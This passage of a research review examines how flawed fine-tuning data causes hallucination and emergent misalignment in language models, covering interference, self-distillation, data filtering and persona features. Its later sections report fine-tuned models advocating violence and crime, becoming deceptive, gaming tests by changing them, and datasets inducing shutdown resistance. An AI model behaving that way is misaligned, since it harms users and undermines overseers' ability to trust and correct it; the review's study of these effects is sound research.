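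Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second set kept that even spread for familiar questions, but the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models usually chose correctly on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards giving all four letters the same probability, while the other moved towards an even split between B and C.

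A second experiment used trivia questions with written answers. A model trained on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model instead gave that answer more often as the questions became less familiar. They then put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen training questions, and the model said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The effect therefore depended on which training questions had that answer.

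### Interference with existing knowledge

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute a model's loss of answers it used to give every time to interference, in which learning a fact about one subject disturbs what the model has stored about similar subjects. A habit of guessing about unfamiliar subjects does not explain this loss.

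The first experiment repeated the earlier result with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. With only known facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Two explanations other than interference could account for the damage. The model may learn to answer regardless of what it knows, or it may have limited room for facts, so that new ones push out old ones. To separate these from interference, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and the number of facts were the same for both kinds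 of name, so both should do similar damage if the cause were a guessing habit or a lack of room.

With a million invented places, realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points and codes by no more than 4, although the model learned every new fact in both cases. The team also tested names that were partly realistic and partly code. With 10,000 places of each kind, the loss rose with the realism of the names, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names and 10.3 for fully realistic ones. In the base model's internal representations, the names' similarity to real cities increased in the same order.

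A simplified model of memory explains why similarity would matter. Let $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ be the vectors that represent a new subject and an old one inside the network. After one training step on the new fact, the score of a possible answer $y$ for the old subject changes by

$$\Delta s_y = c_y \,(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}})$$

where $c_y$ depends on the answer and the size of the step. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan too, because the two names have similar vectors. Enough such changes can push "Greece" above "Italy".

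The experiment is strong evidence against the explanation that the model simply ran out of room, since it learned a million coded facts with little loss. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the model acquired a habit of guessing. Codes are easy to recognise, so the model could have learned to answer freely about them without changing how it treats real names. The similarity scores also predict only the order of the losses, not their size. Codes scored 0.45 for similarity to real cities and realistic names scored 0.71, a much smaller difference than the difference in their effects. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their account is qualitative.

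Both processes could occur in the same model. Kang and colleagues studied a model's answers about unfamiliar subjects, while Kaplan and colleagues studied facts that a model had known well.

### Self-distillation

If interference is the cause, a developer could protect old facts by limiting how far the model's outputs move during training. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts so that it learns the format, then save a frozen copy. Training continues on all the facts, with an added penalty for departing from the copy's token probabilities:

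$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{copy}} \parallel p_\theta)$$

They set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. The method resembles the penalty that Shi and colleagues used to keep short biomedical answers from shortening the model's other answers, but here the penalty applies to the new training examples.

| Method | Accuracy on known facts | Accuracy on new facts |
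|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, taught the model the question format but almost no new facts. That would suit a developer who wants to change an assistant's manner but not its knowledge. In models with seven and eight billion parameters, self-distillation kept accuracy on known facts at about 95%, compared with 85–86% for ordinary SFT. Training only the attention layers was not enough in these larger models, and the team had to train just one component of those layers.

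Self-distillation also helped with real demonstrations, though the evidence is weaker. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so the larger drop is about 17 answers. The models' general answers received about equal ratings.

These tests do not show whether self-distillation stops a model from guessing about things it never learned. The method also cannot distinguish true new facts from false ones, so it would presumably help a model learn both.

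### Limiting answers to what the model knows

Another approach is to limit the demonstrations to what the base model already knows. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) arrived at this approach in *FLAME* after an experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote training biographies with and without access to retrieved documents. With retrieval, 55.4% of the claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without. Yet the model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies was slightly less accurate, at 35.7%, than the model fine-tuned on the others, at 37.9%. The gap was much wider in preference tuning. Accuracy dropped to 23.5% when the retrieval-based biographies served as the preferred answers, compared with 41.6% when the model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers without retrieval.

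Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, sorts prompts by whether they call for facts. For those that do, it replaces the human answers with answers from the base model, prompted with five human-written examples. Other prompts, such as requests for stories, keep the human answer. The team applied it to Llama 2 70B and 3,200 demonstrations from OpenAssistant. The resulting model averaged 19.5 false claims per biography instead of 26.8, and 19.9 correct ones instead of 21.1. Its general answers were about as good as before, but its accuracy did not improve on one of the other two factual tests.

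In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared FLAME with more selective methods on the same collection, using the much smaller Qwen3-4B. UNIT, an earlier method, deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, asks the base model five questions about each claim. It keeps the claim if at least two answers support it and no more than two contradict it. A language model then rewrites the demonstration without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. The table gives results for biographies of 500 people.

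| Training answers | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite reduced the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones, and the model refused to write about half of the people it was asked about. Most of these refusals were for people the ordinary model had made things up about. UNIT achieved a smaller improvement, with almost no loss of supported claims and almost no increase in refusals.

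FLAME did not help here, perhaps because a four-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes in its own answers and then trains on them. Text from the base model can contain falsehoods the model has learned as well as guesses.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A developer can also keep the unfamiliar questions and change their answers. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning, which finds the questions a model gets wrong and trains the model to respond to them with a phrase such as "I don't know".

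Gekhman and colleagues tried this relabelling on their half-unknown dataset. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the relabelling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. The relabelling therefore cut wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers from 43% to 36%. Further training did not lower the accuracy of the answers the model gave, so the relabelling also removed the harm from learning unknown facts.

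Later models have a similar drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, using 1,000 questions with retrieved documents. All three refused more of the questions that had no available answer, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. One of them, Trust-Align 7B, refused 401 answerable questions, although the model it was based on got 52.4% of these right. This is partly because Trust-Align learned to refuse whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the test also accepted answers from memory.

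*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to generalise refusal training to new domains, and that later fine-tuning can erode its effects.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a partly competing explanation that does not depend on demonstrations. They prove that pretraining produces errors even if every pretraining document is true, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who select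 models by these scores will therefore favour models that guess.

In the results of Gekhman and colleagues, the model that says "I don't know" has lower ordinary accuracy than the one that always answers (36% against 43%), although it gives far fewer wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. At $t = 0.5$ the deduction is one point, so the abstaining model would score about 14 points per 100 questions and the one that always answers would score about −14.

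The same base model, judged by the same test, became less accurate when its training data contained more unknown facts. Scoring that rewards guesses can't explain this difference, so demonstrations must have an effect of their own. They can't be the whole cause of hallucination, since base models hallucinate before any fine-tuning. If scoring is the main cause, removing unknown facts from demonstrations will achieve little while developers keep rewarding guesses.

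### Why fact-checking misses these examples

The audits of public datasets looked for false, unsupported or malformed answers, so their error rates exclude correct answers containing facts that a model had not learned before fine-tuning. A fact-checker would pass all of these answers, because whether they count as errors depends on the model being trained.

Becker and colleagues provide one of the few estimates for real assistant data. In the OpenAssistant demonstrations, about 21% of the claims that required knowledge were unknown to Qwen3-4B. The rate for the same dataset would probably be lower with a larger model.

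Some ways of making demonstrations more accurate could increase the share of facts that are new to the model. A specialist will know details that rarely appear on the web, and a stronger teacher model may supply correct facts that a smaller student model never learned. Developers therefore need to test the answers against the base model as well as reliable sources, and to repeat the test when they change the base model, even if the demonstrations stay the same.

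## Experiments on behaviour outside the subject of the faulty data

In the experiments described so far, models gave wrong, invented or badly formed answers. Some faulty demonstrations can also make a model recommend crimes or express a wish to control people, in conversations unrelated to the training data. Researchers have produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, many times, mostly with data in which every answer is deliberately bad. It is much less certain that ordinary mistakes can cause it.

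### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to get money quickly and advocating human eradication.

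Flaws in the training code do not by themselves explain the change in behaviour outside coding. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the change did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational.

Wrong advice is closer than insecure code to the errors that audits find in demonstration data. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each subject. In one example, a user has frequent nosebleeds after visiting a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends spending more time in the sauna. The subtly wrong one recommends taking aspirin beforehand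 to thin the blood, which would make the bleeding worse.

The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave each copy 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a request for ten ways to make money fast. A copy trained only on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. A grading model checked the responses for malicious intent and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The sets of wrong advice all caused similar levels of misalignment, higher than insecure code did, while the sets of correct answers caused none.

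Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because the team discarded and resampled absurd or satirical answers, which were more common from models trained on obvious errors. Even so, subtle errors, which an auditor is most likely to miss, were at least as harmful as obvious ones.

### How much of the data has to be wrong

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding answers to produce even a mild effect.

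*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports a similar experiment on GPT-4o, using training data in which 10% to 90% of the answers were correct, three runs for each mixture, and the same kind of alignment test. The thresholds were higher.

| Study | Subject | Share of wrong answers at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Health, subtle errors | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Code | 75% |
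| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Finance, health and law | Above 75% |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Code | No effect at up to 90% |

These measurements do not support the paper's alarming summary of them. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data dramatically harms performance in the subject, but not moral alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant, while the discussion and conclusion describe a severe loss of both performance and alignment, starting at 10%. The plotted results, as the captions describe them, agree with the results section about alignment. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and has a commercial interest in developers worrying about data quality.

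The two studies on health advice may have found different results partly because the second tested its models at temperature 0, which can hide misaligned answers that would appear at higher temperatures.

The error rate also doesn't fully predict behaviour, because some bad examples have much more influence than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used attribution methods to choose among them. Training on one 5% of the bad examples led to misalignment in up to 60% of answers, while training on a different 5% led to only 20%. Removing a fifth of the bad examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones were removed.

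The length of training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment generally increased as a model's loss on its training data fell. One of the models was Qwen2.5-32B, trained on risky financial advice. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that had learned the advice without also becoming misaligned.

### Flawed answers and newer models

Most early studies counted bad answers to at most a few dozen questions, which gives little idea of other changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues instead used 3,202 prompts to test eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test prompts on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts.

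They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If $r$ is the rate of bad answers, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that deceives in half of the tests before fine-tuning and in 65% afterwards has a shift of 0.3.

Six of the datasets come from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), which reported that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's broad traits. Three contain flawed answers about medicine, mathematics and politics. The other three train a bad trait directly, such as flattery or making up facts.

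The errors in the mathematics set are the closest to ordinary mistakes. Models trained on it gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues, but their deception shift was 0.31. The deception test pressures a model to deny something it knows or has read in the prompt. Across the datasets, models trained on good answers became slightly less deceptive, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have caused the shift.

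The deception result is somewhat uncertain. Two language models judged the answers, and their agreement with a human annotator on deception was only 0.44 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned models had also lost 23 points on a school mathematics test. This loss of ability could affect their other scores, although across all the datasets it was only weakly related to deception.

Wang and colleagues had found a similar difference between evaluations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for instance by changing the tests the code had to pass. The model gave no misaligned answers to the main evaluation questions, but it became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have.

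Susceptibility varied enormously between models. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift over all behaviours | Deception shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

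Model size makes no clear difference, but the two newest models changed least. In Gemma 4, the overall shift was small and mostly due to deception. Qwen3.8 hardly changed. Newer models may resist the effect, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less influence on Qwen3.8 because they used LoRA, which reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) did produce misalignment in an earlier related model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it on insecure code. Each result in the table comes from one training run per dataset, so it doesn't show how much the outcome would vary if the team repeated the training.

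The original finding did not fully replicate in these models. Averaged over all eight, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard questions, though it increased discrimination. Wrong financial advice produced misaligned answers 18% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment, but found that seemingly minor properties of the training data changed the result greatly.

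### What the model may infer about the speaker

The leading explanation is that training on bad answers makes a model more likely to imitate the kind of person who would give them. Advice to take aspirin and skip the doctor, for example, could come from someone careless, malicious or joking, and a model that imitates such a person may also suggest robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that each tend to become active in a recognisable context. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then raised or lowered the activity of individual features while the model was writing, a technique called steering.

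In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activated on prompts that told the assistant to play a character without rules. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Among the models trained on advice or code, its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

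The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the health or code answers were wrong. At that error rate, the models still scored zero for misalignment on the behavioural tests, which detected it only when far more answers were wrong.

Another test shows why training would activate this feature. The team raised the feature's activation in GPT-4o before any fine-tuning and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the sets of wrong advice and rose on nearly all the sets of correct advice. A shift towards this character therefore makes the wrong answers easier to predict, even before the model has learned anything about nosebleeds or cars.

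GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers because it was instructed to, so the text might carry traces of a deliberately bad writer that errors from other sources would lack. To address this, the team used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number with no text to imitate, but broad misalignment still appeared in several subjects. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

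Later work found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned open models. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified its persona direction before training any misaligned model and compared it with random directions. This design makes it more likely that the direction causes the behaviour and does not just describe models that have already become misaligned.

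### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If that were the main cause, fine-tuning should cause little misalignment in a model that had no safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This result is hard to explain by erosion alone, though erosion may still contribute in some models.

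Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar prompts. They trained several models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport, then tested them on 822 prompts from real chats. For each prompt, they measured how far its representation in the original model was from the average representation of the training prompts. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less harmful as this distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

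This is good evidence against a complete change of character. It fits a more modest version of the persona explanation, in which the probability of each speaker depends on the prompt. Training on bad medical advice would then make a malicious speaker much more likely on a question about diet but only a little more likely on a request to translate a sentence.

Their other results suggest that there is more than one bad character. Misalignment directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were very similar, but those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. In one model trained on bad medical advice, suppressing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that code-trained models were more likely to mention a desire for control, while advice-trained models were more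 likely to give users harmful recommendations.

The format of the data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues changed the format of their datasets but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into short programs, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The advice was just as bad, so a theory based only on what an answer implies about its writer would not predict such a large drop.

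Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this damage from a shift towards harmful characters. To separate the two, it proposes an experiment that trains the model on the harmful data while preserving how it plays other characters.

### Intent, harm and consistency in ordinary mistakes

The datasets that cause emergent misalignment differ from ordinary faulty data in several ways, one of which is that their answers are often dangerous as well as wrong. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for instance, a "misaligned" answer confidently endorses a harmful action, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without consulting anyone. A contractor who mistakenly writes that Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil isn't endorsing anything harmful.

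Betley and colleagues' experiment with educational code is the best evidence that apparent intent matters, because it kept the flaws and changed only their stated purpose. However, the text is the only evidence of intent available to a model. A sincere but dangerous mistake about aspirin reads exactly like a malicious one, so the writer's honesty alone offers no protection.

The evidence is mixed on whether errors must be harmful to cause misalignment. Training on wrong explanations of mathematics misaligned GPT-4o about as much as training on wrong medical advice, although mathematical errors such as the claim that a certain method always finds the best solution are harmless. Training on the mathematics mistakes from *Persona Vectors* caused no misalignment on the standard questions. The experiments used different models and different styles of answer, so it is unclear which difference explains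 the results.

Consistency probably matters more. When all 6,000 answers are wrong, carelessness is a poor explanation, because even careless people are sometimes right. A simple calculation shows how this depends on the error rate. Suppose a model can imitate an ordinary speaker, who is wrong in a share $e$ of answers, or a bad speaker, who is always wrong. To match data with an error rate of $q$, it must give the bad speaker a weight of

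$$w = \frac{q - e}{1 - e}$$

An error rate of 10% in the data gives the bad speaker no weight if the ordinary speaker is already wrong 10% of the time, but a weight of about 8% if the ordinary speaker is wrong only 2% of the time. Mistakes on easy questions, which the ordinary speaker rarely gets wrong, should therefore be more dangerous than mistakes on hard ones. This might also help explain why code needed a higher share of bad answers than health advice, since competent programmers often write insecure code. The calculation leaves out other things the model could learn, such as the false claims themselves, and no experiment here tested it directly.

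It also suggests that clustered errors are riskier than scattered ones. If a dataset is 10% wrong overall but every answer about drug interactions is wrong, the bad speaker could get a high weight on those questions, and this could spread to similar ones. A researcher could test this by training two models on the same number of wrong answers, scattered in one dataset and concentrated in the other. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which has a language model predict misalignment from training data, reflects a similar view. Its instructions distinguish what a model "adopts" from "isolated errors" and treat the prevalence of bad examples as a separate cause.

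The most direct test used mistakes that people had made. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on three sets of bad data: 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, 6,000 functions with security flaws from public software, and 1,876 broken or rule-breaking examples from a broader collection of questions. They compared each set with good data of the same kind. Some models gave misaligned answers, but these had also become incoherent. Once the team excluded incoherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The bad data produced only slightly and inconsistently worse results than the good data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

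This null result is encouraging but limited. Models became incoherent after as few as 5 to 10 training steps, and several in the comparison had trained for only 5 to 15 steps, so they may not have learned much from the errors. The researchers believe the models became incoherent because human writing is too unlike GPT-4o's own. When GPT-4o made small changes to the wording of four of the datasets, incoherence and misalignment both fell. The researchers do not rule out that human mistakes could cause emergent misalignment, especially if the data is more clearly malicious.

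These experiments suggest that a small share of scattered, harmless mistakes in a dataset is unlikely to cause broad misalignment. They give less reassurance about dangerous advice from a faulty teacher model, which can repeat the same kind of error thousands of times in fluent, confident prose. Such data resembles the datasets used in the experiments much more closely than data containing human errors does.

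Checking for errors would still not catch every dataset that changes behaviour elsewhere. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes an automated search that found 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples and chose between possible effects were right 63% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Because the search selected for surprising effects, the collection does not show how common they are in practice. However, the training that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest suggests that they also occur by accident.

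## Trials of finding, removing and correcting bad examples

A dataset of a million demonstrations is too large for anyone to read, so developers who want to clean one usually rank its examples by an automatic score and delete or rewrite the worst-scoring ones. This works only if the score distinguishes wrong answers from correct but unusual ones. The result also depends on how many good examples are lost along with the errors.

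### Scores based on the model's own probabilities

During training, a model assigns a probability to every token it is supposed to imitate, and wrong answers might tend to get low ones. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built four error scores on this idea. Each uses $p_{e,l}$, the probability that the model gives to token $l$ of the demonstrated answer in epoch $e$. The most successful score is the average token probability, with a minus sign so that higher scores are more suspicious:

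$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{e,l}$$

Here $E$ is the number of epochs and $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The other scores are perplexity, which penalises very unlikely tokens more heavily; minimum probability, which uses only the least likely token; and area under the margin, which compares each token with its most likely alternative.

All four scores are averages over the epochs. Averaging helps because a network often memorises a wrong answer only later in training, so the early epochs retain some evidence of the mismatch between its predictions and that answer. Using only the last epoch lowered the best results by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

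The team measured each ranking by its average precision. To calculate this, one goes down the list, notes at each faulty example what share of the examples so far are faulty, and averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores close to the share of faulty examples in the whole list.

| Errors | Faulty examples | Clean examples | Random order | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
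| Planted in the Public Pool of Prompts | 12,237 | 12,237 | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Natural, Super-NaturalInstructions | 585 | 1,088 | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Natural, Alpaca | 146 | 173 | 45.1% | 55.4% |

Many of the planted errors were crude. In some tasks, for example, the team swapped answers between examples, so the answers had little to do with their prompts. The score was better at finding planted faults in answers (89.4%) than at finding prompts that the team had cut in half (68.0%).

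The table may also overstate how well the method works, because it gives the result from the best of four model sizes for each dataset. The smallest model was best for the planted errors and for Alpaca, but the second-largest was best for Super-NaturalInstructions. A developer whose dataset has no error labels would not know which size to use.

Plausible errors are hard to find from token probabilities because most of a plausible answer is normal text. For example, Alpaca's mean of 6.4 instead of 6.8 has only one wrong digit. Suppose the answer is 50 tokens long and the model gives that digit a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.90 for the right digit. The error then lowers the average probability by only 0.017, and a single unusual word could lower it just as much. The minimum probability would pick out the digit, but it would also pick out a rare surname in a correct answer. In the tests,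 ranking by minimum probability seldom did much better than a random order.

Systematic errors may be even harder to detect. If hundreds of answers use the same wrong method for percentages, the model learns the method and gives those answers a high probability, so the few correct ones look suspicious. Correct facts that the model could not already reproduce also get low probabilities.

The results for particular types of error are less clear. The 14 factual and arithmetical errors from Alpaca ranked well above chance (55.7% against 29.8%), but this is too few examples to rely on. The 77 cases of noise ranked close to chance (49.8% against 48.4%), probably because leftover text such as "No input required." is in the prompt and the score covers only the answer.

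Errors in converted datasets are easier to find by scoring whole tasks, since a faulty template can spoil most of a task's examples. Ranking the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions by their median perplexity gave an average precision of 69.3%. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 48.1% for single examples, because the chance level may differ.

### Early trials of filtering and rewriting

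A language model can also check answers against what it learned in training, which may reveal errors in fluent text. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every answer in Alpaca from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA models on them.

GPT-4 rated the resulting models above models trained on all of Alpaca and above models trained on 9,229 randomly chosen examples. Three people then compared the answers that the filtered and full-data versions of the 13-billion-parameter model gave to 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered version won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

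The gains were much smaller on tests with fixed answers. The table gives scores for the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Test | 9,229 random examples | 9,229 filtered examples | All 52,002 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| BBH, reasoning | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP, reading | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Filtered examples beat random ones on every test, although the gain on HumanEval was one problem out of 164. On MMLU, the closest of these to a test of factual knowledge, the full dataset did best despite its errors.

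The filter removed 82% of Alpaca, far more than the share of wrong answers that audits have found in similar data. ChatGPT must therefore have given many correct answers a score of 4 or less, perhaps because they were brief or dull. A looser threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples and produced a model roughly as good as the one trained on the full dataset. The stricter filter also removed 88% of the programming examples, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is why the model trained on the remaining data showed no advantage in coding.

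LIMA, a set of 1,000 demonstrations, is another influential example from 2023. According to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it showed that users could prefer a model trained on as few as 1,000 carefully chosen examples to models trained on noisier datasets ten times larger. But LIMA also differed from those datasets in its sources, length and style, so the result does not show how much the accuracy of the answers mattered.

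Other researchers tried rewriting the answers instead of deleting them. Rewriting keeps every prompt, so no subject disappears from the data. In 2023, Peng and colleagues kept Alpaca's instructions and had GPT-4 write new answers. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting model was better at reasoning and mathematics than the original Alpaca. However, Peng and colleagues replaced good answers along with bad ones, so the benefit may have come from GPT-4's fuller explanations. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues replaced only the faulty answers, about 8% of their data, the model's score barely changed.

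These trials used models and teachers that are weak by current standards. Data from a better teacher has fewer errors for a filter to find, and those errors are probably more plausible.

### How many good examples a filter removes

Suppose 5,000 of a dataset's 50,000 examples are wrong, an error rate of 10%. A detector with a recall of 60% flags 3,000 of them. If its precision is 50%, only half of the examples it flags are wrong, so it also flags 3,000 good ones. Deleting all 6,000 leaves 2,000 errors among 44,000 examples, an error rate of 4.5%.

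A more sensitive detector can also wrongly flag many more good examples. When Gemini judged medical answers, for example, it flagged 90% of those a clinician had rejected but also 34% of those the clinician had accepted. The second column below applies those rates to the same 50,000 examples.

| | Recall 60%, precision 50% | Recall 90%, precision 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers deleted | 3,000 | 4,500 |
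| Good answers deleted | 3,000 | 15,300 |
| Wrong answers left | 2,000 | 500 |
| Good answers left | 42,000 | 29,700 |
| Error rate afterwards | 4.5% | 1.7% |

Gemini's precision was 35% in the medical sample, where one item in six was bad. It fell to 23% here because errors were rarer, so the judge had more good answers to flag by mistake. Test sets with many errors, like those of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, will therefore overstate precision for most real datasets.

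Whether the second detector is worth using depends on the kind of errors in the data. Random errors at a rate of 10% may do little harm, and losing a third of the good answers could easily be worse. If the errors are systematic, where the remaining ones are matters more than how many there are, because a detector could catch thousands of scattered errors and still miss most of one cluster.

A filter deletes some kinds of good examples more often than others. In mathematics, keeping only examples with verified answers may have made results worse because it discarded more of the hard problems than of the easy ones.

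Suppose that, instead of deleting the 6,000 examples flagged by the first detector, the developer has a stronger model rewrite them, and it gets 90% of them right. The dataset keeps all 50,000 prompts and has 2,600 wrong answers, or 5.2%. That is slightly worse than the 4.5% after deletion, but the developer has 47,400 good answers instead of 42,000. Some of the 600 bad rewrites may replace answers that were correct.

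### Comparing selection methods with random choice

A filter makes a dataset smaller as well as changing its contents, so a fair trial compares it with the same number of examples chosen at random. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, did this for six methods that need no outside judge. One of them, called IFD, scores how little the prompt helps the model predict the answer:

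$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the answer, given the prompt}}{\text{loss on the answer alone}}$$

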